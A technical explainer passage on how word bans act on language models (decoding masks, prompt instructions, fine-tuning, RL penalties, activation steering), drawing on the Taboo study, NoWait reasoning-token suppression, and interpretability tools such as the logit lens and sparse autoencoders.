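# Banning words from a language model's output: how deep each method reaches

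## How a model picks its words and where a ban can act

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to calculate which pieces of text are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce answers this way. People who build on these models sometimes want to keep particular words out of the answers, such as profanity, stock phrases, or the solution to a guessing game.

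A developer can ban a word in four main ways. They can use software to block it during generation, forbid it in the prompt, train the model further on example answers that use other words instead, or use a different kind of training that deducts points each time the word appears. Any of these methods can produce text without the word, but they act at different points in the system, and what else changes besides the vocabulary depends on where the method acts.

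A developer might ban moral words such as "wrong" and "ought" so that the model describes the consequences of an act and leaves the moral judgment to the reader. Some philosophers, more radically, hold that moral terms describe nothing real and that people would do better to give them up.

### From text to a score for every token

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An algorithm picks the vocabulary in advance from the strings of characters that occur most often in a large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. One word can correspond to several tokens, which complicates a ban. "Wrong" at the start of a sentence and "wrong" after a space are typically separate entries, and a model can also assemble a word from smaller pieces. *Semantic Gravity Wells*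 (Rana, 2026), a study of why instructions against a word fail, therefore counts up to eight spellings of every forbidden word (four patterns of capitals, each with and without a leading space). Anyone who bans a word has to decide which spellings to include and whether the ban also covers words like "wrongly" and "wrongdoing".

The model turns each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in the embedding table. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and more than a hundred in some large ones. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing list instead of overwriting it, so information accumulates from layer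 to layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, such as the entries of the embedding table and the matrices inside each layer. They are the same in every conversation. Activations are the temporary values the model computes from its weights and the text it is processing, so changing a word in the prompt changes the activations.

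At the top of the stack, one more matrix converts the activations at the last position into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*. Take the unfinished sentence "Lying to her would be", and pretend that the vocabulary holds only three words, with a logit of 3 for "wrong", 2 for "harmful" and 1 for "fine". The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Many systems first divide the logits by a setting known as the temperature. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works a similar example and shows that a low temperature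 concentrates probability on the top word while a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of 0.5, "wrong" would rise to 0.87.

The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, writes the next input as $e_{t+1} = E[o_t]$. The program looks up the token it has just chosen, $o_t$, in the embedding table $E$ and uses the list of numbers it finds there as the next input. The loop ends when the program draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or when the text reaches a maximum length.

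### Four places for a ban

A decoding-time ban acts at the very end of this path, between the logits and the draw. Before softmax runs, the software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity:

$$z_v \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for every forbidden token } v$$

Setting a token's score to minus infinity, which engineers call masking, means the token can never come up, because *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), which compares word bans in the party game Taboo, applies a mask at every step of generation. Masking is routine and has other uses. Krishnamurthy prints code that masks all but the few most probable tokens, a common way to keep random draws sensible. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists a variant that allows only tokens that fit a formal grammar, which is how developers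 get a model to produce valid data files.

In the example, masking "wrong" leaves exponentials of 7.4 and 2.7, which give "harmful" a probability of 0.73 and "fine" a probability of 0.27. "Harmful" is still 2.7 times as likely as "fine", as it was before the mask. But in a hundred runs of the sentence, the model would now choose "fine", the opposite verdict, about 27 times instead of 9.

A mask multiplies the probability of every surviving token by $1/(1-p)$, where *p* is the total probability of the forbidden tokens before the mask. The factor is about 3 when *p* is 0.67 and 20 when *p* is 0.95, so a mask distorts the output most where the model was most likely to choose a forbidden word. A real vocabulary softens this somewhat because it contains many other ways to condemn a lie, such as "cruel", "dishonest" and "a mistake". Their probabilities rise by the same factor as that of "fine",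 which still triples when *p* is 0.67.

The mask doesn't change any of the activations behind that first choice, because it applies after the layers have finished and only removes an option from the draw. Its effect on later tokens is less clear, because the substitute token goes back in as input. If the draw lands on "fine", the next calculation starts from "Lying to her would be fine", and the most likely continuation may well be a reason why it is fine. Krishnamurthy describes the same dynamic for factual errors, where later predictions build on an unlikely token once it is in the text, and nothing in the architecture pulls the text strongly back. But the stored activations from when "wrong" was the most likely token are still there, and attention can still use them at later positions, so experiments are needed to find out which influence is stronger.

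An instruction ban changes the model's input. The developer adds a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'wrong'" to the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or to the user's message. The logits change from $f_\theta(x)$ to $f_\theta(c, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, *x* for the text so far and *c* for the tokens of the instruction. The function stays the same, but its input is longer. Krishnamurthy points out that once generation starts, a prompt is just the first part of the token sequence and has no special status. No part of the software enforces the instruction. It works to the extent that earlier training has produced weights that respond to such instructions by lowering the logits for the named word.

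If the instruction lowers the logit of "wrong" from 3 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, "wrong" keeps a probability of 0.09, while "harmful" gets 0.67 and "fine" gets 0.24. An instruction can make a word rare but not impossible, because softmax gives every finite logit some probability. The instruction could instead change the other logits too, by raising "harmful", lowering "fine", or making the whole answer more cautious. Unlike the effect of a mask, these changes can't be calculated with a formula. The instruction also puts the forbidden word into the input, which can backfire.

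The other two methods change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on example answers, in this case answers that someone has rewritten without the forbidden word. For a prompt *x* and a rewritten answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives each token of the rewritten answer a high probability, given the tokens before it. Barolo notes that this is the same loss as in the original training on web text, only with different material.

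The formula contains no term for the forbidden word. "Wrong" becomes less likely only because it is never the next token in the examples. If the rewritten sentence is "Lying to her would be harmful", the loss at the last word is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit equals that token's probability, minus 1 for the token in the example. A training step therefore raises the logit of "harmful" in proportion to 0.76 and lowers those of "wrong" and "fine" in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. Training thus favors the replacement chosen by the person who rewrote the sentence, while the mask raises the probabilities of "harmful" and "fine" by the same factor.

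Training can adjust the three logits only by changing the model's weights, which the model also uses to produce every other sentence. A change that makes "wrong" less likely after "Lying to her would be" may also make it less likely in "the wrong address", or alter something with no visible connection to the word. Standard fine-tuning updates every weight. Methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, which Barolo also describes, keep the original weights fixed and train small additional matrices. For a word ban, the added matrices still count as a change of weights, because they alter the computation in every conversation while they are attached.

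A reinforcement-learning penalty also changes the weights, but it works on the model's own output instead of on examples. The model generates many answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Krishnamurthy writes the usual goal as a reward minus a second term that measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A word ban subtracts one thing more:

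$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) - \lambda\, n(y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, *R* is the ordinary reward for a good answer, $n(y)$ is the number of forbidden words in the answer *y*, $\lambda$ is the deduction for each one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Krishnamurthy compares the KL term to an elastic band.

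To see how this differs from fine-tuning, suppose the deduction is 1 and nothing else affects the reward. The average score over many samples is −0.67. Many algorithms compare each answer with that average, including the simplified one that Krishnamurthy reproduces from a small open-source project. Answers with "wrong" score below the average and become less likely. Answers with "harmful" and answers with "fine" score equally far above it, so both become more likely. The penalty doesn't favour either replacement, though the ordinary reward *R* might. In the ideal case, the result resembles a soft mask stored in the weights.

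### Three measures of depth

A ban's depth can mean at least three different things, though people tend to speak of "deep" and "superficial" bans as if there were one scale. A ban can be deep in one sense and superficial in another.

The plainest difference between the methods is whether they change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning and a reinforcement-learning penalty do, but a mask or an instruction doesn't. This determines how long a ban lasts and who can lift it. An instruction loses its direct influence once the conversation grows so long that the instruction drops out of the context window, the text that the model can process at one time. A mask is part of the software around the model, so anyone who runs the same weights with other software gets the forbidden words back. A change in the weights is present in every copy of them, whatever software runs the model.

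We can tell how far a ban reaches into the computation by comparing the same model's activations with and without the ban, to see at which layers and positions they differ. A mask doesn't change any activations at the step where it acts. An instruction, like a mask, leaves the weights unchanged, but it affects activations in every layer because each layer processes the instruction's tokens and its attention can carry information from them to later positions.

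However, a difference in the activations may not affect the word the model picks. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, questions with a one-word answer and an instruction not to give that answer. Rana then copied the activations at the answer position from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 17, the swap changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. Effects first appeared at layer 18, and the largest came in the last two layers, in cases where the model had obeyed. So the early layers at that position do not carry the ban, though later layers can still pick it up from the positions of the instruction itself. "Reach" therefore has to cover both where the activations differ and where the difference affects the output.

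Conversely, fine-tuning may change billions of weights but do little more than lower one word's score at the final step, leaving the earlier computation mostly unchanged. It may also do much more. The loss doesn't determine which happens, because it depends only on the output probabilities, and many different sets of weights could produce the same probabilities.

The remaining measure is whether the ban affects the model's self-conception. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, define this as a model's representation of what "I" refers to and what makes up its identity, including judgments about whether it would survive a given change, such as the deletion of its weights. For word bans, it helps to use the term a little more broadly, for whatever the model represents "I" as referring to and takes to be true of itself, as shown by its statements and choices. This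 doesn't assume that the model has experiences. Hao and Ho say they study the behaviour that follows from self-descriptions, and they found that fine-tuning models on statements about "I" also shifted the models' choices.

A model that no longer produces the word "wrong" might still use different words to describe itself as having views on how people should treat each other, or it might start describing itself as having none. Knowing how much a method changes the model's weights isn't enough to predict which will happen. A system prompt that assigns the model a character can alter its self-descriptions for one conversation without changing any weights. Fine-tuning the model to remove a verbal tic, on the other hand, may change many weights without affecting how it describes itself.

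Compliance, the share of outputs that contain no forbidden word, does not measure how deep a method reaches. A mask that covers every spelling guarantees perfect compliance, yet it changes less inside the model than any other method.

### Two tools for reading activations

Outputs alone can't show how far a ban reaches, so researchers need a way to interpret the activations. The simpler of the two common tools is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. The matrix that converts activations into logits normally runs only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it after an earlier layer as well:

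$$P^{(\ell)}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)_v$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, "norm" is a rescaling step that the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result is the probability that token *v* would have if the calculation stopped at that layer. In Rana's model the forbidden word stayed near zero through layer 21 and then rose steeply. In the example about lying, a researcher could check whether "wrong" climbs in the middle of the network even though it never appears in the text. Under a mask it must climb exactly as it would without one, at least at the first forbidden word. Under an instruction or after fine-tuning it might not.

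*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for people outside the field, cautions that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may not be what the model uses or goes on to produce. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer rank highly at the final layer, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does, and that it hardly works on several models, including BLOOM and OPT. A high reading for "wrong" halfway through the layers might therefore come from the lens, so it is safer for research on bans to compare readings with and without the ban than to put much weight on either alone.

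The logit lens also reports only in tokens. It can show that "wrong" has faded, but it can't directly show whether the concept has faded too or has merely shifted to other words. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to that question. It is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

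Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, each $f_i$ is the strength of that direction, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given text. Researchers call the directions features, and some match recognisable concepts. Candussio and colleagues used about 65,000 features for one late layer of a small Google model. To find the feature for a forbidden word, they ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and took the feature that responded most strongly to it.

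Features can be used to change a model's computation as well as to read it. Candussio and colleagues pushed the activations away from the directions of the forbidden words while the model was generating, a ban that acts directly on the internal computation without changing any weights. They also warn that a feature can represent a concept cleanly but have little causal influence on the output. If a feature for wrongness stays active under a ban, that is evidence that the model still represents the concept. Finding out whether the concept affects the answer takes a further experiment that alters the feature and checks whether the answer changes.

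## Blocking words during generation: the Taboo game and the word "wait"

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using the most obvious clues, which are listed on the card. The game suits research on word bans because a player can't win just by avoiding the forbidden words, for example by saying nothing.

Candussio and colleagues copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo and gave them to two models that anyone can download. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and gpt-oss-20b, a larger OpenAI model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They ran gpt-oss-20b with and without that reasoning step. Each description could have at most 30 words. As a baseline, the models described every target word from a prompt that didn't mention the forbidden words.

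### Four bans on the same cards

In the instruction ban, the prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the model to avoid the target word itself, so they could see how often it would give the answer away.

The second ban is a fixed mask. Before generation starts, a program reduces each forbidden word to its dictionary form and to its stem, the part that remains without the endings. It then bans every token in the model's vocabulary that begins with one of those forms or is itself the beginning of one. The mask applies at every step of the description but not during gpt-oss's reasoning, where the model can write any word.

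The third ban works by backtracking and blocks nothing in advance. The program lets the model write until a word is complete and compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If they match, it deletes the word, goes back to the position of its first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model carry on from there. (Antislop, a program for removing stock phrases from machine-written prose, also works by backing up and trying again.)

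The fourth ban, which the researchers tried only on Gemma, steers the activations. Here the prompt doesn't mention the forbidden words at all. The program takes the sparse-autoencoder feature it has found for each forbidden word, averages their directions into one direction *d*, and changes the activations after layer 29 of 34 at every step:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the sign and strength of the push, which here is away from the forbidden words, and the factor $\lVert h \rVert$ scales the push to the size of the activations. A drawback of averaging is that, with five forbidden words on a card, each word's own direction makes up only a fifth of the sum.

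Candussio and colleagues describe prompting as the shallowest of these methods, masks as deeper and steering as the deepest. That order matches how far inside the system the experimenter has to go. Ranked by how far the ban reaches into the computation, a prompt is deeper than a mask.

### Why a mask bans too much or too little

Suppose the forbidden word is "carpentry" and the model writes it as two tokens, "carp" and "entry". A mask can't block the full word because it has no token of its own. Masking both pieces blocks the word, but it also stops the model from writing "carp" when describing fish or "entry" when describing doorways.

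Inflection makes this worse, especially in Italian, where a verb has dozens of forms. A program that bans only exact spellings lets the plural and the past tense through. One that bans everything with the same stem catches them, but also blocks unrelated words that start with the same letters. The fixed mask in the Taboo study banned far too many tokens, an average of 469 per card out of 262,145. On the card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, one of the forbidden expressions was "per la miseria". The program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions, the beginning of "larghezza" ("width") and the English word "permitting".

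Backtracking avoids most of this because it checks whole words, but it takes more computation because the model has to write some passages twice. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) uses a compromise that takes less. The program stores each forbidden word as a sequence of tokens and blocks the last token only when the earlier ones are already in the text. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the third becomes impossible once the model has written the first two. Allowed words can still use the same tokens, but when the block applies, the model is already partway through a word and has to finish it some other way, perhaps as "Alternative".

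None of these programs works on meaning. A synonym or a translation of the forbidden word passes every one of them.

### Compliance and guessable descriptions

The table gives the results for Gemma. A description counted as valid if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same root as a forbidden word and no mention of the target. To measure how informative the descriptions were, the researchers gave each one to a judge model, which saw neither the card nor the answer. They then checked whether the first token of the target word was among the judge's ten most probable next tokens.

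| Gemma 3 4B, % of 194 cards | No ban | Prompt | Fixed mask | Backtracking | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid descriptions | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| Target in top ten, Gemma as judge | 24.7 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 21.1 |
| Target in top ten, gpt-oss as judge | 9.3 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

Under both masks, Gemma failed only when its description named the target. If compliance means only avoiding the forbidden words, both masks reached 100%. The same distinction seems to explain why the paper reports 55.7% for steering in one place and 56.7% in another, since 1.0% of the steered descriptions named the target and the higher figure doesn't count those as failures.

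These leaks were much more common with gpt-oss. Without reasoning, it named the target in 12.9% of its descriptions when there was no ban, 3.1% under the prompt and 17.5% under either mask. The increase under masking is roughly what one would expect, because once the best clue is blocked, the answer itself may be one of the most likely tokens left. The prompt may have prevented leaks by making it clearer that this was a guessing game with rules.

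Without reasoning, only about 82% of gpt-oss's descriptions were valid under the masks because of the leaks, compared with 72.2% under the prompt and 24.7% with no ban. With reasoning, the prompt did best at 97.4%, ahead of the fixed mask at 92.3% and backtracking at 87.1%. A model that reasons first can check a draft description against the list of banned words before answering, but the mask doesn't give it that list.

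Both judges and the human readers found target words easier to guess from Gemma's masked descriptions than from its prompted ones. Eight people read the systems' descriptions and guessed correctly from 38.1% of the masked ones, 31.0% of the steered ones and 23.4% of the prompted ones. These percentages work out to 24 out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64, so the gaps could easily be luck. For comparison, people guessed 85% of the words that another person had described in writing.

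Candussio and colleagues suggest that a mask forces the model to use less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes its descriptions overcautious and vague. The figures for Gemma are consistent with this. For gpt-oss without reasoning, the result depends on the judge. The masked descriptions were easier to guess than the prompted ones with Gemma as judge, but slightly harder with gpt-oss as judge. The result from Gemma is also hard to use because more than a sixth of those masked descriptions contained the answer.

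### Whether the concept survives

Steered descriptions often broke the rules, but they made the target easier for Gemma, the judge, to guess than masked descriptions did. Candussio and colleagues infer that a steered model loses access to the forbidden words but keeps its associations with them, so it can still describe the target well.

A simpler explanation is that the steered model mostly still had access to the forbidden words, and using them made its descriptions easier to guess. It used a forbidden word verbatim in 31.4% of its descriptions and a close relative in another 11.9%. Forbidden words are on the card because they are the best clues. The baseline is consistent with this, since it has the most violations and the highest guessing rate with both judges. Separating the two explanations would require comparing only descriptions that obeyed the rules, but the published averages also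 include those that broke them. With gpt-oss as judge, steering also did worse than either mask.

The steered descriptions also drifted out of Italian 44.8% of the time, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6.4% under masks and none under prompting. Steering strong enough to change the language of a whole description has probably disturbed more than the forbidden concepts. For "semolino" (semolina), for example, the steered model described a pimple. The drift is therefore weak evidence for the claim, although a model that had lost an Italian word but kept the concept could use the English word instead, and a checker built for Italian would miss it.

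The case that the concept survives is stronger for masks, and it rests more on how a mask works than on the guessing scores. A mask acts only after the layers have finished, so whatever the model represented about the concept is still there at the first blocked word. It is less certain what happens to that representation afterwards. Under a mask, one model described semolina as a small drop of salty liquid, like a tear, which is fluent but has nothing to do with semolina. Perhaps the mask blocked the natural noun after "small", and the model then competently described whatever noun replaced it.

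### Blocking "wait" in reasoning models

A Taboo description is only a sentence or two long, so a substituted word has little text after it to influence. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" are common in this working, often where the model goes back over a step.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models need these words by blocking them. To build a list, they ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, and picked out the most frequent words. The published list has 17 entries: "wait", "hmm", "oh" and "ah"; words for checking ("check", "double-check", "verify"); words of doubt or contrast ("maybe", "but", "however",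 "alternatively", "alternative"); and very ordinary words ("now", "again", "any", "other", "another").

For each model, a program then collected every token that contained one of these strings and gave it a large negative logit, which in practice works like a mask. As in Italian, matching by string also catches unrelated words, such as "Ohio" for "Oh" and "know" for "now", so the researchers checked the matches by hand and removed those that made no sense. They call the method NoWait.

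Blocking the words seemed to do almost no harm to accuracy in mathematics. QwQ-32B wrote 31% less on AIME 2025, and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, it wrote 30% less and its accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.5%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus had similar results. The reductions in length were large and consistent, but the small differences in accuracy on AIME mean little, because five runs of 30 problems give only 150 answers, and two percentage points is three answers.

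The paper's other results don't fully support the claim in its summary that the method shortens reasoning without compromising the model's usefulness. The score of Qwen3-32B, a later Alibaba model, fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, wrote 40% to 60% less and lost between 1.8 and 7.3 points on four benchmarks. Distilled models, which are fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, had the largest losses, and the losses grew with the difficulty of the problems. Wang and colleagues concluded that models trained by reinforcement learning can do without the words, unlike distilled models.

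In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) reran NoWait as a comparison for their own method of shortening reasoning. The two papers share four models. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 without and with the ban.

| Accuracy on AIME 2025, % | Wang and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7 → 64.4 | 68.3 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B (distilled) | 78.0 → 61.3 | 69.2 → 56.7 |
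| Qwen3-4B (distilled) | 70.0 → 56.7 | 59.6 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 40.0 → 31.3 | 37.6 → 26.7 |

The papers agree about the distilled models. For Qwen3-32B, the one model in the table that had reinforcement learning, the first paper reports a small loss and the second a loss of nearly 12 points. Song and colleagues' results call for caution because they were promoting a competing method, and because every NoWait score they give for AIME is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests a single pass through the 30 problems. Still, accuracy fell on both the 2024 and 2025 exams for all six models they tried, and twelve drops in twelve comparisons are hard to attribute to chance. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the ban lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by less than a point.

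Other tests also gave mixed results. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) identified words that are more probable in a model's wrong solutions than in its right ones. For a distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights, these were "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If". Blocking them lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 81.0% to 77.3%, and blocking the corresponding words in QwQ-32B lowered its average from 74.7% to 70.1%. The words were therefore helping the models answer correctly. They are presumably more probable in wrong solutions because models write them when something has gone wrong. *When Is Thinking Enough?* also objects to NoWait, on the grounds that blanket suppression can disrupt reasoning that was going well.

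By contrast, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that lowering the logits of "wait", "hmm" and six similar expressions in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights hardly changed its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and saved about 1,000 tokens per answer. Yu and colleagues blocked a longer list, which included "I" and "we", in two small distilled models. The larger one improved from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. When they instead blocked equally common words unrelated to reflection, the model did slightly worse on all four benchmarks than with the reflection words blocked. So the result depends on which words are blocked, not just on having a smaller vocabulary.

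Some of these gains probably come from the model finishing more of its answers, which can raise its score without improving its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, but Wang and colleagues found that the same 7-billion-weight model needs about 7,800 on average for AIME 2024. Under a limit like that, anything that makes the model write less, such as a ban on "wait", will let it finish more often. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* likewise reports that failures due to excessive reflection or truncation dropped from 86% to 37%.

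### What comes back in other words

The transcripts show more directly that checking can continue without the forbidden words. Wang and colleagues print two solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same pair of equations. In the ordinary one, the model repeatedly breaks off to check again and derives essentially the same algebra five times. In the NoWait solution, it checks twice without using any of those words, rejecting an invalid root as soon as it appears and testing the final numbers in both equations, and then stops. Yu and colleagues also found that their models kept verifying and revising without the usual markers.

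Another pair of transcripts from the NoWait paper comes from QvQ-72B, an Alibaba model that answers questions about videos. The question was how a pendulum's energy changes when a woman adds something to her apparatus. The banned words included "any", "another" and "other". While reasoning in English, the model wrote 任何, Chinese for "any", then 另一个, Chinese for "another", and later "otros", Spanish for "other". The mask had blocked the English spellings, but the model could still express their meanings in other languages. This is better evidence that a concept survives the blocking of its word than the guessing scores in the Taboo study, though it is only one transcript and the concepts are very simple.

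In the same transcript, however, the ban cut the response from 2,119 tokens to 445, and the step that justified the answer is missing. Without the ban, the model worked through several possibilities, recalled that energy is conserved when there is no friction, and chose the answer that the energy stays the same. Wang and colleagues present the shorter response as more straightforward, but it only describes the video, remarks that the demonstration was well structured, and gives the same answer. Either the model had settled on the answer without writing out the argument, or it guessed.

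### What the model has computed before it writes "wait"

If a mask removes the word but not the computation behind it, it matters what that computation contains. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the activations at the token just before "wait" in a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find features jointly in this reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from. For each of 32,768 features, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if the feature were set to zero. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

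They then boosted or reversed these features one at a time while the model was looking for three primes that add up to 100. Some features seemed to affect only the word, and boosting them produced only "wait wait wait". Others changed what the model did next, so that it went back to its original approach, said it didn't know things, recalled irrelevant facts, or wrapped up and answered. Many features in this second group made "wait" less likely, so returning to an earlier step doesn't depend on writing the word that usually signals it.

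Most of these results come from one prompt, so they show what can happen more than how often it happens. A larger check used 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which the model had solved. Boosting any of four features for the first 100 tokens made solutions 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth, the only one that promotes "wait".

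If the model is in a state that leads it to start over, blocking "wait" removes the most likely opening word but doesn't change the state, so the model can still start over with "Let me go back". This would explain why checks reappear in other words, but not why Qwen3-32B lost 12 points.

### How altered text changes the reasoning

The loss probably comes from the altered text, which the model reads back as input. If "Wait, is that right?" becomes "So the answer is 14", the model continues from text that gives 14 as the answer. The stored activations may still favour checking the answer, but they now compete with the effect of a sentence that presents it as final.

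The overall effect has an exact form. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the unmasked model writes a particular text *y* that contains no forbidden token, and let $p_t$ be the total probability of the forbidden tokens at step *t* of that text. The mask's factor of $1/(1-p)$ for a single step then multiplies up over the whole text, which the masked model writes with probability

$$q(y) = p(y) \prod_t \frac{1}{1-p_t}$$

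The masked model can write only what the original model could have written, but it writes some texts more often, and the product determines which. For example, two solutions may be equally likely before the ban, but the first passes three points where "wait" had a probability of 0.5, and the second passes three where it had a probability of 0.1. The mask makes the first solution 8 times as likely as before and the second 1.37 times as likely, so the first is now almost six times as likely as the second.

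So the mask favours texts in which the model repeatedly came close to reconsidering but went ahead anyway. To get solutions that happen not to need a "wait", someone could instead let the unmasked model write many solutions and discard any that contain the word. The remaining solutions would keep their original proportions, without the mask's shift towards those in which the model nearly reconsidered.

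How much this matters depends on what the "wait" would have introduced. Hwang and colleagues interrupted solutions at many points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. That probability tended to jump at one point rather than rise steadily. A "wait" before the jump usually introduced a change of approach, while one after it usually introduced another check of a result the model already had. The later ones appear to be mostly unnecessary. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflection after a first answer mainly confirms it, and that stopping the model soon after that answer cut token use by 29.9% on five mathematical benchmarks and lowered accuracy by 3.8%. This is about the same token saving as NoWait achieves on QwQ-32B, and it doesn't require banning any words.

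This would explain the pattern in the NoWait results. On easy problems the model gets the answer early, most of its "waits" come afterwards, and the mask cuts repetition. On AIME more of the "waits" come before the answer, and the mask sometimes keeps the model from catching a mistake. This explanation is plausible but not established. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and note that someone would have to intervene on individual "waits" to confirm what each does.

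The model's training matters too. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced where the word comes from. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 cases the model still almost never used the word. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. But of 14 models that began without the word and then learned from written reasoning traces, 13 started using it.

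Models can clearly learn to solve these problems without "wait". But a model that learned to check its work with "wait" may still do worse when software blocks the word, because blocking doesn't change the weights that learned the habit. Training with a penalty on reflection words, as in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), could change the habit itself. One model in the study by Hwang and colleagues hints that the strength of the habit matters. Its developers had fine-tuned it on only about 1,000 reasoning traces, and it wrote "wait" often, but the word rarely led to a large rise in the probability of the right answer. Blocking the words associated with its wrong answers didn't hurt its average, which went from 70.2% to 71.2%.

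Kou and colleagues also tested whether the model's use of "wait" depends on the preceding text. They took correct working on a problem, made a copy with one arithmetic error, had the model continue both, and counted how often "wait" or a similar expression followed within two sentences. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have released its training stages, reinforcement learning made these expressions more useful for distinguishing faulty working from correct working, but it also made the model more likely to write them when nothing was wrong. Blocking the word in such a model removes many false alarms and some warnings of real errors, because the mask applies whether or not there is an error.

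## Telling a model not to use a word

Unlike a mask, a written instruction doesn't always work. In the Taboo study, gpt-oss-20b often broke the rules when it answered without reasoning. Candussio and colleagues found that even with reasoning, it sometimes used relatives of the forbidden words, though never the words themselves.

### When the instruction fails

To find out when such instructions fail, Rana put together 2,500 prompts that each have one expected answer. They include idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), everyday knowledge and some deliberately surreal sentences. Another language model answered every candidate prompt without seeing the expected word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered two versions of each prompt. The plain version began "Answer with exactly one English word", and the other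 added "Do not use the word", followed by the expected answer. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all.

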